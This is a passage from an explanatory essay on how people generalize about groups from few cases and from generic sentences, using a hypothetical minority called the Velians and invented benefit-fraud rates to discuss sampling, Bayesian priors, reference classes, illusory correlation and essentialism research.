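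Fraud is harder to study because it is rare. Even if 2% of Velians offend, a random sample of 20 will contain no offenders about two times in three. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the auditor's rates of 2% and 0.95%, a researcher would need roughly 2,000 people from each group. In the survey of 200 Velians, three admitted to fraud, which gives an interval of about 0.5% to 4.3%, so Velians might offend at the same rate as their neighbours or more than four times as often. That interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the survey covered an unusual town or that people lied to the interviewer.

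News stories are a little more like a sample if the chatbot searches for benefit fraud without naming a group. Suppose it finds 50 reports of convictions, and the user's five Velians are among them. Velians then make up 10% of the people in the reports, with a Wilson interval of 4% to 21%. That interval includes their 5% share of the adult population, so the reports don't show that Velians are overrepresented among convicted people. Editors may also prefer stories about immigrants, or mention where someone comes from only when it is abroad, and no formula corrects for that.

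### How uniform people expect a group to be

In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while at other times thousands of instances without a known exception prove very little. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, answer that much depends on how uniform we believe the things in question are. We expect all samples of a chemical element to behave alike, so if one sample conducts electricity, we conclude that the element does.

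Bayesian statisticians often describe beliefs about an unknown rate with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. Before any evidence, the expected rate is a/(a + b). After a random sample of n people, k of whom have the trait, it is (a + k)/(a + b + n). Someone who is confident that the group is mixed would use large values of a and b. Someone who expects nearly everyone or nearly nobody to have the trait, but doesn't yet know which, would use values far below 1.

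| Random cases seen, all with the trait | Expected rate with Beta(0.1, 0.1) | Expected rate with Beta(10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 92% | 52% |
| 3 | 97% | 57% |
| 20 | more than 99% | 75% |

Both people start at 50%, and a single case takes one of them to 92% and barely moves the other.

A starting point of 50% is far too high for fraud, but the contrast remains if both people start by expecting 1% of Velians to offend. Someone who thinks of Velians as a varied population might start with a Beta(1, 99) prior. If five randomly chosen Velians all turn out to be offenders, this person then expects a rate of about 6%. An essentialist, who thinks Velians are by nature either nearly all honest or nearly all dishonest, might start with Beta(0.001, 0.099), which also has a mean of 1%. After the same five cases, the essentialist expects a rate of 98%.

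The user's five stories aren't a random sample, so they shouldn't change either person's view of the group. But among people who forget this, essentialists make a much bigger mistake. An essentialist who thinks of a group's nature as a weak tendency, which only some members act on, would expect more variety, so their prior would be less like Beta(0.001, 0.099).

Expecting uniformity within a group is sometimes right, and it needn't involve essentialism. If a licensing board writes to one Velian engineer that it doesn't recognise Velian diplomas, we can conclude that it will reject other Velian engineers for the same reason, because the letter reveals a rule that the board applies to all of them.

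Nisbett and colleagues tested whether people consider how uniform a kind of thing is when they generalize about it. They asked 46 students to imagine exploring a Pacific island and finding a new bird, a tribe called the Barratos and a rare element called floridium. Some students read about one case of each, others about three or 20. The cases of each kind always shared a property, and the students estimated how many others of that kind on the island would have it.

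When one sample of floridium burned green or conducted electricity, students most often estimated that 100% of floridium would do the same. They also generalized readily from the brown skin of one Barratos man to the rest of his tribe. They did not generalize this way from one obese man, and their estimates for obesity rose with the number of cases, unlike their estimates for floridium. When the 46 students explained their answers about obesity, the 31 who mentioned variation among people had given an average estimate of 53%, and the five who mentioned uniformity had given an average of 79%.

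Part of the difference between floridium and obesity could be due to students knowing that most people aren't obese. They would then have given a low estimate even if they had never thought about variation. The difference between the 31 students and the five is better evidence because they were all answering the same question, although five is a very small number. The results also suggest that people don't treat a group as uniform in every respect. A user could reasonably expect Velians to share a language but differ in honesty.

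How uniform a group seems depends partly on whether the observer belongs to it. Nisbett and colleagues describe an experiment by Quattrone and Jones in which students at Princeton and Rutgers watched a video of a man making a choice, such as whether to wait alone or with others. The students then guessed what 100 people in the same study had done. They generalized more from the man's choice when they believed he attended the other university. Nisbett and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 students in Michigan and found a difference of similar size, but because the sample was smaller, the difference could more easily have been due to chance. Some students first had to list the most common subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university in question, and this made them generalize more, mainly about their own university.

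A Velian who reads the five stories can compare these men with other Velians she knows, such as her cousins and her dentist. Someone who has never met a Velian has little to compare them with, and could easily assume that Velians are all much the same.

### Choosing the category

Suppose the five convicted Velians are also all men, tenants and benefit claimants. The stories support "men are fraudsters" exactly as well as "Velians are fraudsters", but the user didn't ask about men. In philosophy, a case's reference class is the population we treat it as an example of. The user, or perhaps a headline writer, has chosen one of several possible reference classes without giving a reason.

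The choice can make a difference between groups disappear. Only people who claim benefits can commit this kind of fraud. Suppose 20,000 of the 50,000 Velian adults claim benefits, perhaps because their diplomas don't count and their wages are low, while 180,000 of the 950,000 other adults do. The auditor's figures then give

Velian claimants: 1,000 / 20,000 = 5%

Other claimants: 9,000 / 180,000 = 5%

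Velians still offend at about twice the rate of other adults, even though Velian claimants offend at exactly the same rate as other claimants. A minister who wants to know how much fraud to expect from each community needs the rate per adult. A clerk deciding whose form to check sees only claimants, so whether someone is Velian is irrelevant to her decision.

The narrowest class that fits a case takes the most information into account, but it may contain too few people to give a useful rate. For example, "Velian men aged 34 who rent in the harbour district and claim housing benefit" might describe only three people. A wider class gives a more stable rate, but the people in it resemble the case less, so someone has to decide which resemblances matter.

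The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a more general reason why we can't make that decision from evidence alone. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he invented the word "grue", which applies to anything that someone examines before a certain future date and finds green, and to anything else if it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Yet "all emeralds are green" implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that they will be blue. The observations fit both sentences, so we must have some other reason for expecting later emeralds to be green.

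Goodman's example is about which property to project, and the Velian problem is about which group to project it to, but the difficulty is the same. Five convictions fit "Velians commit benefit fraud", "male tenants commit benefit fraud" and any number of stranger generalizations, such as "people whose names appeared in the newspaper last spring commit benefit fraud". *Properties of inductive reasoning* (Heit, 2000), a review of 25 years of psychology experiments, also treats what makes a case generalizable and what makes a property projectable as separate questions.

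Goodman proposed that we prefer terms people have often projected before, which favors "green" over "grue." This works fairly well for emeralds but poorly for social groups. People have projected traits onto nationalities and religions for centuries, often without evidence, and Goodman's rule would count that history in those categories' favor. It is better to ask, as Emerick and Hildebrand would, what could connect the category to the trait. Being a claimant is connected to benefit fraud because only claimants have the opportunity to commit it. Being Velian might be connected to it through low wages or a confusing form, but someone would have to show that.

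### How people generalize from few cases

People often generalize from a case even after being told that it is atypical. In 1980 the psychologists Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett published a study that used a story about a woman on welfare. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, they told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told a third group neither. The story influenced readers' opinions of welfare recipients about as much when they had been told she was atypical as when they had been told she was typical. A chatbot that only adds "these cases may not be typical" to the five stories will therefore probably do little to stop readers from generalizing.

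People can judge small samples better when the role of chance is obvious. Nisbett and colleagues gave 157 students a problem about David, who is choosing between two colleges. His friends at the small college like it, and his friends at the Ivy League university have many complaints. He then spends a day at each and has the opposite impression. Of the students who read only this, 74% recommended the Ivy League university. Other students also read that David had listed everything he might see and picked his visits by dropping a pencil on the list. In this group, only 56% recommended the Ivy League university, and students mentioned the small size of David's sample more often.

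Picking visits at random made David's impressions better evidence, yet students gave them less weight, apparently because the pencil reminded them that one day was only a sample. When students compared the two versions side by side, most who had a preference correctly judged the random visits to be better evidence. So *Beware of samples!* may underestimate what people can understand, though it is probably right about what they do unprompted. Nisbett and colleagues suggest that chance is easier to notice in some areas than in others. Sports fans accept that any team can beat any other on a given Sunday, but few people think of someone's behaviour at a single meeting as a matter of chance.

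People can also misjudge groups even when they see a complete and balanced set of cases. In 1976 David Hamilton and Robert Gifford showed people 39 statements, each about a good or bad act by a member of one of two invented groups. The larger group had 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller group had 9 good acts and 4 bad ones, so 31% of the acts were bad in each. Participants still associated bad acts with the smaller group. Psychologists call this an illusory correlation. Carraro, Negri and colleagues (2014) found it again with the same numbers of acts among Italian students (*Implicit and Explicit Illusory Correlation as a Function of Political Ideology*), as did Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2017) with 240 students in Barcelona (*The moral foundations of illusory correlation*).

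| Study | Judged share of bad acts, larger group | Judged share of bad acts, smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton and Gifford | 34% | 44% |
| Carraro and colleagues | 39% | 59% |
| Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia | 44% | 52% |

Dislike of minorities can't fully explain the error, because the groups in Hamilton and Gifford's experiments were invented, and when good acts were the rare ones, participants associated the smaller group with good acts. But real minorities are small by definition and crimes are rarer than ordinary behaviour, so outside the laboratory the error will usually count against minorities. Someone who read perfectly balanced reports about Velians and their neighbours might still think worse of Velians afterwards.

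Costello and Watts (2019) argue in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation* that the direction of this error is rational. If we know nothing in advance about how common bad acts are, we should start from a Beta(1, 1) prior and, after seeing k bad acts out of n, estimate the rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2). That gives 9/28, or 32%, for the larger group and 5/15, or 33%, for the smaller one. The smaller group's estimate is slightly higher because a smaller sample should move us less from our starting point of 50%.

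This defence explains one percentage point of the ten-point gap that Hamilton and Gifford's participants showed. Costello suggests that forgetting accounts for the rest, since people who remember only a few of the statements are reasoning from an even smaller sample. Bott (2020), in *New Insights Into Cognitive Processes in Pseudocontingency Inference*, objects that the formula can't move an estimate across 50%, though participants' judgements often cross it, as the 59% and 52% in the later studies did.

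The defence also assumes that people have no idea how common bad acts are. Someone who knows that only about 1% of people commit fraud might start from Beta(1, 99). If they then saw 8 offenders in a random sample of 26 neighbours and 4 in a random sample of 13 Velians, they would estimate rates of 7% for the neighbours and 4% for the Velians. The smaller sample again moves the estimate less, but this time the estimate starts low, so it stays lower for the Velians. For rare offences, then, it can be rational to judge a group more favourably because fewer of its members have been seen, which is the opposite of what people did in these experiments.

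Hamilton and Gifford thought that a bad act by a member of a small group stood out and was easier to remember. According to Bott, later experiments that separated memory from guessing did not find that people remembered such acts better. Bott favours the explanation that people notice which group and which kind of act are common, assume that the two go together, and then link the rare group with the rare acts. *Illusory correlations revisited* (Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder, 2011) reports that the effect was stronger in people with less working memory, who would find it harder to keep track of the combinations of group and act.

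Rare combinations may still get special attention if they are strange enough. In 2007 Jane Risen, Thomas Gilovich and David Dunning studied what people infer from one unusual act by one member of an unusual group. Hartland, in *One-Shot Illusory Correlations and Stereotype Formation*, describes three of their experiments, in which 194 students read sentences, for example about an astronaut who likes to collect dead animals. Students spent longer on sentences that paired a rare group with a rare act, remembered them better, and wondered more whether the group and the act were connected. An astronaut who collects dead animals is much odder than a member of "Group B" who tells a lie, which may be why memory mattered here and not in the experiments that Bott reviews.

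In a further experiment, 133 students watched a video in which an Asian or a white student kept asking to borrow a camera after the interviewer had refused. They then saw a different person, also Asian or white, holding up incomplete words such as D E _ _ N D, which can become "depend" or "demand". Students chose pushy words such as "demand" more often when both people were Asian. Mind Hacks' *Lesbians* (2008), a blog post about the research, adds that students who chose interview questions for another person showed a similar bias.

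An existing stereotype of Asian people as pushy can't easily explain this, since students who had watched the pushy white student did not complete the Asian man's cards in the same way. But completing a word shows only that an idea has come to mind, not that the student believes most Asian people are pushy. The experiments on attention are more directly relevant to the Velian user. Few readers wonder whether nationality had anything to do with benefit fraud committed by a man from the majority, but they readily wonder about it when the offender is Velian, and they can easily mistake asking the question for having evidence.

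More evidence can correct these errors. Psychonomic Society's *The full moon and my toddler* reports that illusory correlations disappear with more training, and Bott found that people were much less likely to be misled when they searched for information themselves. But people may stop searching too soon. In *Learning Too Much From Too Little*, Bai, Uddenberg and colleagues ran six experiments in which 1,565 people saw computer-generated faces and how much each person had supposedly given away. Face shape and generosity were unrelated across the whole set, but the researchers could choose the first examples to suggest a pattern. Participants picked up a false pattern from as few as three faces, and those who were free to stop looking often did so before the remaining faces could correct it.

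Searching therefore helps mainly when it goes beyond the examples that prompted the question. The Velian user who stops at five stories stops much too early, as does a chatbot that runs one search and summarizes the results.

### What one case can prove

A single case can prove a "some" claim and disprove an "all" or "none" claim. But few people seriously say that all Velians are fraudsters or that none are, so disproving either claim doesn't settle most disagreements about Velians.

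One case can also show how something happened, which is often more useful. Suppose that in one of the five stories, a Velian man collected housing benefit at two addresses for three years because the benefits office never compared its lists. This proves that a gap in the office's checks made the fraud possible. It doesn't show how many people used the gap, and it gives no reason to single out Velians, since every claimant in the country had the same opportunity.

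Another story might report that a woman entered her monthly wages in the box for weekly wages on a form she couldn't read, and that the court convicted her anyway. That is enough to show that an honest mistake on the form can lead to a conviction. An investigator who reads the story knows what to look for in the other files.

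## How common a trait must be for a generic to be justified

Suppose the investigator reads every file and confirms the auditor's finding that 2% of Velian adults commit benefit fraud in a year, compared with 0.95% of other adults. Even with evidence this strong, people can still disagree about whether it justifies saying "Velians commit benefit fraud". On some theories, a generic can be true when 2% of the group have the trait, and on others it is false unless more than half do.

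### More than half, or more than other groups

The linguist Ariel Cohen thinks generics have two readings. On the absolute reading, "Velians commit benefit fraud" is true only if more than half of Velians commit it. "Ducks lay eggs" is true on this reading, even though fewer than half of all ducks lay eggs, because Cohen counts only the ducks that have the trait or one of its alternatives. *Generics and Alternatives* (Kochari, Van Rooij and Schulz, 2020) explains that the alternatives to laying eggs are other ways of reproducing, such as live birth. Male ducks do neither, so Cohen leaves them out, and most of the remaining ducks lay eggs.

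Whether the sentence about Velians is true depends largely on what we treat as the alternatives to benefit fraud. If the alternative is claiming honestly, only claimants count, and 5% of Velian claimants commit benefit fraud, which is still far below half. We could instead compare benefit fraud with other kinds of fraud, so that only fraudsters count. If 1,000 of 1,500 Velian fraudsters commit benefit fraud, the sentence is then true, because two thirds is more than half. Someone comparing types of fraud might mean this, but hardly any reader would take the sentence that way.

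On Cohen's relative reading, the sentence is true if fraud is more common among Velians than in other groups. This explains why people accept "Bulgarians are good weightlifters", although very few Bulgarians are. Since 2% is more than 0.95%, the Velian sentence is true on this reading, and it would still be true at 0.96%. But if only claimants count, the rate is 5% in both populations and the sentence is false again. Cohen thinks speakers signal the relative reading by stressing the group's name, as in "*Velians* commit benefit fraud". A chatbot's written reply usually has no stress, so readers have to guess which reading is meant.

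Robert van Rooij and Katrin Schulz treat the matter as one of degree. On their contrast measure, a generic is more assertable the larger this difference is:

P(f|G) − P(f|alternatives)

Here f is the trait, G is the group, and the alternatives are the groups we compare G with. The measure distinguishes the sentence about fraud from "Velians face refusals from letting agents", where agents refuse 40% of Velian applicants and 20% of others. Cohen's readings treat the two sentences alike.

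| Test | Fraud (2%, against 0.95%) | Refusals (40%, against 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute reading | False | False |
| Relative reading | True | True |
| Difference between the rates | 1.05 points | 20 points |
| Ratio of the rates | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The difference is about 19 times as large for refusals, but the ratio is slightly higher for fraud, and some theories of generics use ratios. People who want chatbots to describe discrimination in generic sentences therefore cannot defend the sentence about refusals on the relative reading without also accepting the one about fraud. To accept only the sentence about refusals, they need a measure like the difference, or a reason unrelated to how common the trait is.

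Van Rooij and Schulz also argue that many generics are causal, so that being a member of the group must itself make the trait more likely. To check this, we compare Velians with other people in the same circumstances, and weight each circumstance by its share of the whole population. Claimants make up 20% of all adults and offend at a rate of 5% whether or not they are Velian, and nobody else can commit this fraud:

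Velians: 5% × 0.2 + 0% × 0.8 = 1%

Others: 5% × 0.2 + 0% × 0.8 = 1%

By this calculation, being Velian makes no difference and the sentence is false. But the calculation holds benefit claims fixed, as a background circumstance. If Velians claim benefits because licensing boards reject their diplomas, then being Velian leads to claiming, which creates the opportunity for fraud, and the calculation leaves out this effect. Two people could therefore accept the causal theory, agree on every number and still disagree about whether the sentence is true.

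### A threshold that listeners have to guess

*Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes a theory by the cognitive scientists Michael Tessler and Noah Goodman in which generics have no fixed threshold. A listener takes a generic to mean that the trait's prevalence is above some threshold, which she has to guess from what she already knows. A speaker uses the generic if it will bring the listener's estimate closer to the real figure than silence would. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" can therefore be reasonable to say, because listeners expect almost no animals to carry malaria, and raising their estimate slightly makes it more accurate.

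In a simple version of the theory, every threshold from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so the chance that a rate is above the threshold equals the rate. When a listener hears the generic, she therefore multiplies her probability for each possible rate by that rate, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The table shows this calculation for two invented listeners, one trusting and one wary, who hear "Velians commit benefit fraud".

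| Possible Velian rate | Trusting listener, before | Trusting listener, after | Wary listener, before | Wary listener, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40% | 20% | 39% | 10% |
| 1% | 40% | 40% | 39% | 20% |
| 2% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 50% |

The sentence helps the trusting listener, whose probability for the true rate doubles. It badly misleads the wary listener, who began with only a slight suspicion that half of all Velians are fraudsters. It raises her average estimate from 2%, which was almost exactly right, to about 26%. A chatbot answers both kinds of listener and often can't tell them apart. On this theory, a generic that is fine for one user can be a bad choice for another, even though the facts about Velians are the same.

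### Testing the theories against each other

We often can't tell from familiar examples which theory is right. People might accept "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" because mosquitoes carry it more often than other animals do, or because the virus is dangerous. In *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026) separated these factors in a registered study, fixing their predictions and analyses before collecting the data.

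One study analysed the answers of 175 psychology students in Belgium, who read about pairs of invented alien groups. A table showed how many of the 180 sampled members of each group had a trait. The students then rated a sentence about one of the groups, such as "Toabos sleep under trees", from −3 (very unjustifiable) to 3 (very justifiable). About 25%, 50% or 75% of that group had the trait, and the figure for the other group was about 20 percentage points lower, the same, or about 20 points higher. Half of the traits were dangerous. Each student judged all 18 combinations of these three factors.

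| What the researchers varied | Average ratings |
|---|---|
| Prevalence in the group: 25%, 50%, 75% | −1.31, −0.16, 1.40 |
| Prevalence relative to the other group: 20 points lower, equal, 20 points higher | −0.15, −0.03, 0.11 |
| Danger, when prevalence was about 50%: harmless, dangerous | −0.23, −0.09 |

Prevalence alone explained 66% of the variance in the ratings, while none of the four formulas that compared the two groups explained more than 7%. Danger made a detectable difference only when prevalence was around 50%, perhaps because students were unsure how to judge from the numbers alone and looked for other information.

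Part of the advantage for prevalence comes from the design. Prevalence in the group varied by 50 points, but the researchers had to cap the difference between groups at 20 points to keep every percentage between 0 and 100. The cap doesn't explain the whole advantage, because ratings rose by about 0.54 for every ten points of prevalence but only about 0.07 for every ten points of difference between the groups. In one condition, about 25% of one group and about 5% of the other had the trait, a ratio of five to one, well above the Velian ratio. Even so, the comparison with the other group had no detectably larger effect at 25% than at 75%, although the ratio theories had predicted that it would.

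Prevalence never fell below about 25%, so applying the result to a trait with 2% prevalence requires some extrapolation. The aliens also had no history of facing prejudice, and students who judged 18 tables in a row may have paid unusual attention to the numbers. But the researchers advertised the experiment as a study of how people summarize scientific information truthfully and briefly, without numbers, and a chatbot does much the same when it turns a survey result into a generic.

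Comparison with other groups may matter more when people learn about the groups one after the other. In *Differentiation and Generic Sentences*, Rothermund and Deutsch (2025) introduced participants to two kinds of invented creature in turn, such as sea creatures called Aquarids and Neptunians. Some traits belonged to only one kind, and others were equally common in both. People accepted generics about distinctive traits more readily than generics about shared ones, but only for the kind they had learned about second. Most people in the Velians' country learn about the majority first, and Rothermund and Deutsch note that minorities are typically the novel group. So people may accept a generic about how Velians differ from their neighbours more readily than one about how the neighbours differ from Velians.

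The wording of the question matters too. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, asked 321 people whether generics about invented traits of animals were true or false. When half of the animals had the trait, their statistical model estimated a 98% chance that someone would call a generic about a harmless trait true. At the same prevalence, the Belgian students' ratings fell slightly on the unjustifiable side. The materials also differed, but one plausible explanation is that people accept a sentence as true when they wouldn't draw it as a conclusion themselves.

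### Whether danger lowers the bar

According to Leslie's theory, people need little evidence to accept a generic about a dangerous trait. If this held for generics about human groups, "Velians commit benefit fraud" might seem true even if only 2% of Velians did so, while "Velians play the accordion" would seem true only if a much larger share played it.

Mirabile and colleagues found that danger makes generics slightly more acceptable. In their experiment with true and false answers, it had about the same effect as raising the prevalence by almost ten percentage points. In an earlier experiment, where 329 people rated how assertable the sentences were, the effect was equivalent to only three or four points. If these results carried over to Velians, people would judge the sentence about fraud at 2% prevalence roughly as they judge a sentence about a harmless trait at 5% to 12%. Participants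 mostly rejected generics when so few animals had the trait, even when the trait was dangerous.

Fewer people may accept sentences like "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" than linguists assume. Mirabile and colleagues showed 199 people some standard examples from the literature. Everyone agreed that birds fly and dogs bark, but agreement with the five generics about rare dangers, such as "sharks attack bathers", ranged from 47% to 96%. The philosopher Rachel Sterken argues that generics of this kind are false and that people accept them by mistake. They may overestimate how many mosquitoes carry the virus, as Khemlani and colleagues' volunteers apparently did. On that view, if many people accept "Velians commit benefit fraud", that might show only that they overestimate how many Velians commit it.

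Threat has an even weaker effect on whether people accept generics about human groups, if it has any. *Differences in the Evaluation of Generic Statements About Human and Non‐Human Categories*, by Arber Tasimi and colleagues, opens with the observation that men attack people more often than sharks do, yet many people who accept "sharks attack people" would reject "men attack people". In the last of their six experiments, 200 adults judged generics about invented animals and invented groups of people. They accepted 60% of the threatening generics and 53% of the friendly ones about animals, compared with 57% and 56% about people. In another experiment, preschoolers accepted 47% of the threatening generics about people and 70% of the friendly ones. Children that young rarely worry about looking prejudiced, so politeness probably doesn't explain the difference between people and animals.

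These results don't rule out a small effect for people. In the largest experiment, with 800 participants, danger raised the average rating on a seven-point scale by 0.35 for things and 0.16 for people, and chance could easily explain the difference. Tasimi and colleagues also compared dangerous traits with helpful or wonderful ones, which participants may treat differently from neutral traits. Cella and colleagues used neutral traits and reported no significant effect of danger on acceptance, but they had excluded some participants, partly because of their pattern of answers. Mirabile and colleagues reanalysed the data with those participants included. They found that danger raised acceptance as much as an increase of four or five percentage points in prevalence would, though the data covered animals as well as people.

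So there is little reason to think ordinary speakers would accept the Velian sentence at 2% just because fraud is harmful. But the experiments used only invented groups, so they can't show how someone who already dislikes Velians would judge the sentence. That person may accept it at any rate above zero.

### What listeners infer from a generic

A user who reads a generic also has to estimate how common the trait is. In 2010 the psychologists Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman studied this with invented animals. They told some people that, for example, 30% of lorches had purple feathers, and asked whether "lorches have purple feathers" was true. They gave other people only the generic and asked what percentage of lorches had purple feathers. According to Neufeld and colleagues, people accepted the generics at an average prevalence of about 69%, but people who heard the generics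 inferred an average of about 96%. For sentences with "most", the averages were about 77% and 78%.

Researchers call this gap the asymmetry. It could make a claim stronger as people pass it on. Suppose 70% of Velians rent their homes and a journalist writes "Velians rent". If readers respond as Cimpian's participants did, they will conclude that nearly every Velian rents, although many people would accept 70% as enough to justify the sentence.

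In four studies with 665 participants, Cella and colleagues found that the asymmetry was about as large for generics about invented groups of people as for generics about invented animals. It could have been smaller for people, because members of a social group differ from one another more than skunks do, so readers might infer less from a sentence about the group.

Readers do seem to infer that fewer members of a group have a trait when the trait is dangerous. Van Rooij and Schulz's theory predicts that a generic about a danger should suggest a higher prevalence than a neutral one, because frightening traits come to seem typical of a group. Tessler and Goodman's theory predicts a lower prevalence, because people know that such traits are rare. Cella and colleagues found that people inferred lower prevalences for dangerous traits, as Tessler and Goodman's theory predicts. Neufeld and colleagues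 report a similar result from experiments on invented creatures called glippets. People who read that glippets love to play with fire were less willing to apply this to a new glippet than those who read that they love to play with toys, though most creatures presumably prefer toys to fire anyway.

A reader of "Velians commit benefit fraud" is therefore unlikely to conclude that 96% of them do. But the real rate is 2%, so even a reader who guesses 10% will think that fraud among Velians is five times as common as it is.

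### Whether other words have the same effect

Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal, in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, argue that Cimpian's method hid an asymmetry for "most". Participants judged sentences at prevalences of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the researchers averaged the levels each person accepted. Someone who accepts "most" at 70% and 90% gets a score of 80%, even if she would have accepted it at 51%. The problem is clearest with "at least one", which is true at all five levels and so gets a score of 50%, although a single animal is enough to make it true.

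The objection is sound, but averaging inflates the acceptance score for generics in the same way. A person who accepts a generic at every level from 30% upwards scores 60%, so the gap between what that person accepts and what listeners infer is wider than the averages suggest. The objection mainly undermines the claim that "most" is free of the problem, and it doesn't make generics look any safer.

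Reuter and colleagues directly asked some people for the minimum percentage that would make a sentence true, and asked others what percentage they would infer from the sentence. After exclusions, 114 people judged sentences about plain traits of invented animals, such as red feathers, and 104 judged ones about dangerous traits, such as deadly red feathers. For "most", "some", "usually" and "typically", people inferred a higher percentage than the minimum with both kinds of trait, by roughly ten percentage points for plain traits. For generics, the gap was statistically significant only with dangerous traits.

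People in these studies also set a higher minimum for generics than for "most", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept generics on slight evidence. The way the question was asked may explain this. Someone who has to name a minimum may think of a typical generic, such as "tigers have stripes", and pick a high number. The same person, told that 30% of lorches have purple feathers, may agree that lorches have purple feathers. We would need to observe people using these sentences in conversation to know which answer better reflects what they accept. Reuter and colleagues tested only animals, so the gaps for "most" and "some" may not be the same size for groups of people.

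### Choosing a sentence

People can accept a sentence that they wouldn't choose to say. Neufeld and colleagues point out that if 52% of lorches had blue feathers, a person could accept "most lorches have blue feathers" and still prefer to say "roughly half". They report a later study in which cooperative speakers picked the sentence whose likely interpretation best matched the real figure. When speakers' goals conflicted with their listeners', they picked sentences that would mislead listeners to the speakers' advantage. For instance, a politician who wants to cut benefits for Velians would have a reason to prefer "Velians commit benefit fraud" to "2% of Velians commit benefit fraud".

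A careful chatbot should therefore consider what readers will conclude from a sentence, as well as whether it is true. Suppose 52% of Velian adults, or 26,000 people, rent their homes. If users responded as Cimpian's participants did, they would conclude from "most Velians rent" that about 39,000 do, and from "Velians rent" that about 48,000 do. "About half of Velians rent" is only slightly longer and much closer to the truth.

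This choice depends little on whether the asymmetry is unique to generics. If it is, a chatbot can avoid the problem by writing "most" or "some" where these are true, but otherwise those words need the same care. "Some Velians commit benefit fraud" is true, but a reader who takes "some" to mean 10% is as wrong as one who infers 10% from the generic. For a rare trait, the chatbot does better to give the rates, such as "about 2 in 100 Velian adults, compared with about 1 in 100 other adults". None of these experiments tested how people interpret such figures, but figures leave the reader less to guess.

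Generics can also cause errors when one model relies on another's summary. Suppose one model summarizes a survey in which 70% of Velians rent and writes "Velians rent", and another uses that summary to brief a housing charity. If the second model interprets generics as broadly as Cimpian's participants did, it may tell the charity that nearly all Velians rent. The charity could find the mistake only by checking the survey. Keeping the 70% figure in the summary would prevent this.

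A chatbot can use narrower wording without losing its readers' trust. In *Generics in science communication*, participants judged that generic conclusions applied more widely than past-tense conclusions, but found the past-tense ones more credible. "Courts convicted 150 Velians of benefit fraud last year" may well be more believable than "Velians commit benefit fraud", as well as more accurate.

Generics are least misleading when nearly everyone in the group has the trait. If 97% of Velian adults speak Velian, a user who reads "Velians speak Velian" and infers that 96% do is off by one percentage point.

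## Whether generics and group nouns make traits seem innate

A user who learns from "Velians speak Velian" that nearly all Velians speak the language might still be wrong about why. This rarely happens with a language, since people know that a Velian baby raised in another family will speak that family's language. It happens more easily with "Velians are good with money" or "Velians commit benefit fraud". Haslanger and Leslie both worry that listeners will attribute such traits to the nature of Velians, even if the speaker doesn't mention it. Psychologists have tested this in experiments, mostly with invented peoples, and their results conflict.

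### The Zarpie experiments

Much of the case against generics rests on experiments that Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek published in 2012. They gave preschool children and adults the picture book about the Zarpies, in which each page shows one Zarpie with an odd habit. One version uses generic sentences, such as "Zarpies sleep in tall trees". Another describes only the pictured Zarpie, as in "This Zarpie sleeps in tall trees", and a third leaves out the group's name, as in "This one sleeps in tall trees".

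The researchers then asked questions such as which mother an adopted Zarpie child would take after. According to Neufeld and colleagues, both children and adults gave more essentialist answers after the generic version than after either of the others. Readers of the "This Zarpie" version also saw the group's name on every page, so the name alone can't explain the difference.

In another of the 2012 studies, researchers led some parents to hold an essentialist view of Zarpies. These parents used more than twice as many generics as other parents when talking about Zarpies with their children. If both results hold outside the laboratory, parents can pass on a belief about a group's nature without stating it.

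Later experiments mostly support the original ones. Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025), in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, report that the effect lasts for at least several days and begins to appear at around age two and a half or three. They also cite a large, preregistered online experiment by Leshin and colleagues, in which generics again led to more essentialist answers. Most of this research is on American children from the racial majority and from middle- or high-income families, so we know much less about other children.

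### Comparing generics with "most"

"Zarpies sleep in tall trees" differs from "This Zarpie sleeps in tall trees" in grammar, but it also suggests that many Zarpies do so. Saul has objected that a sentence with "many" or "most" might have the same effect as the generic. If so, a chatbot would gain nothing by writing "most Velians work in hotels" instead of "Velians work in hotels".

Hoicka, Saul and colleagues (2021), in *Language Signaling High Proportions and Generics Lead to Generalizing, but not Essentializing*, tested this with 100 children aged five and six and 140 adults. They measured generalizing (expecting a new Zarpie to have the trait) separately from essentializing. Generics, "most" and "many" all led adults and, to a lesser extent, children to generalize, but none led to essentializing. In a second study, with another 100 children and 112 adults, pictures that showed many Zarpies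 with the trait didn't lead to essentializing either.

For adults, "most" and "many" increased generalizing more than generics did, which weakens the case for recommending "most" as the cautious choice. A user who reads "most Velians work in hotels" may be more confident that the next Velian she meets works in one than if she had read "Velians work in hotels". That does no harm if most Velians do work in hotels, but a chatbot shouldn't use "most" merely to sound careful.

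The lack of any effect on essentializing is harder to interpret. With 100 children and several wordings to compare, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect. A newer experiment did find an effect. In *How and when do generic language and structural explanations shape essentialist beliefs*, Shapira, Wolcott and colleagues (2025) had participants read generic, quantified or specific statements about invented groups and then rate the groups on ten dimensions of essentialism. Generic statements raised the ratings broadly compared with both other kinds.

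Rhodes and colleagues think the comparison with "most" matters little for children. Parents seldom use quantifiers when they talk to young children about whole categories, and children often remember quantified sentences as generics anyway. Adults do the same with "most" but not with "some". This is a good reason to think that generics shape children's beliefs more than quantifiers do. It is less relevant to a chatbot, because developers can make it use quantifiers as often as they like, and its adult users can reread the answer.

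### Seeing a kind and seeing an essence

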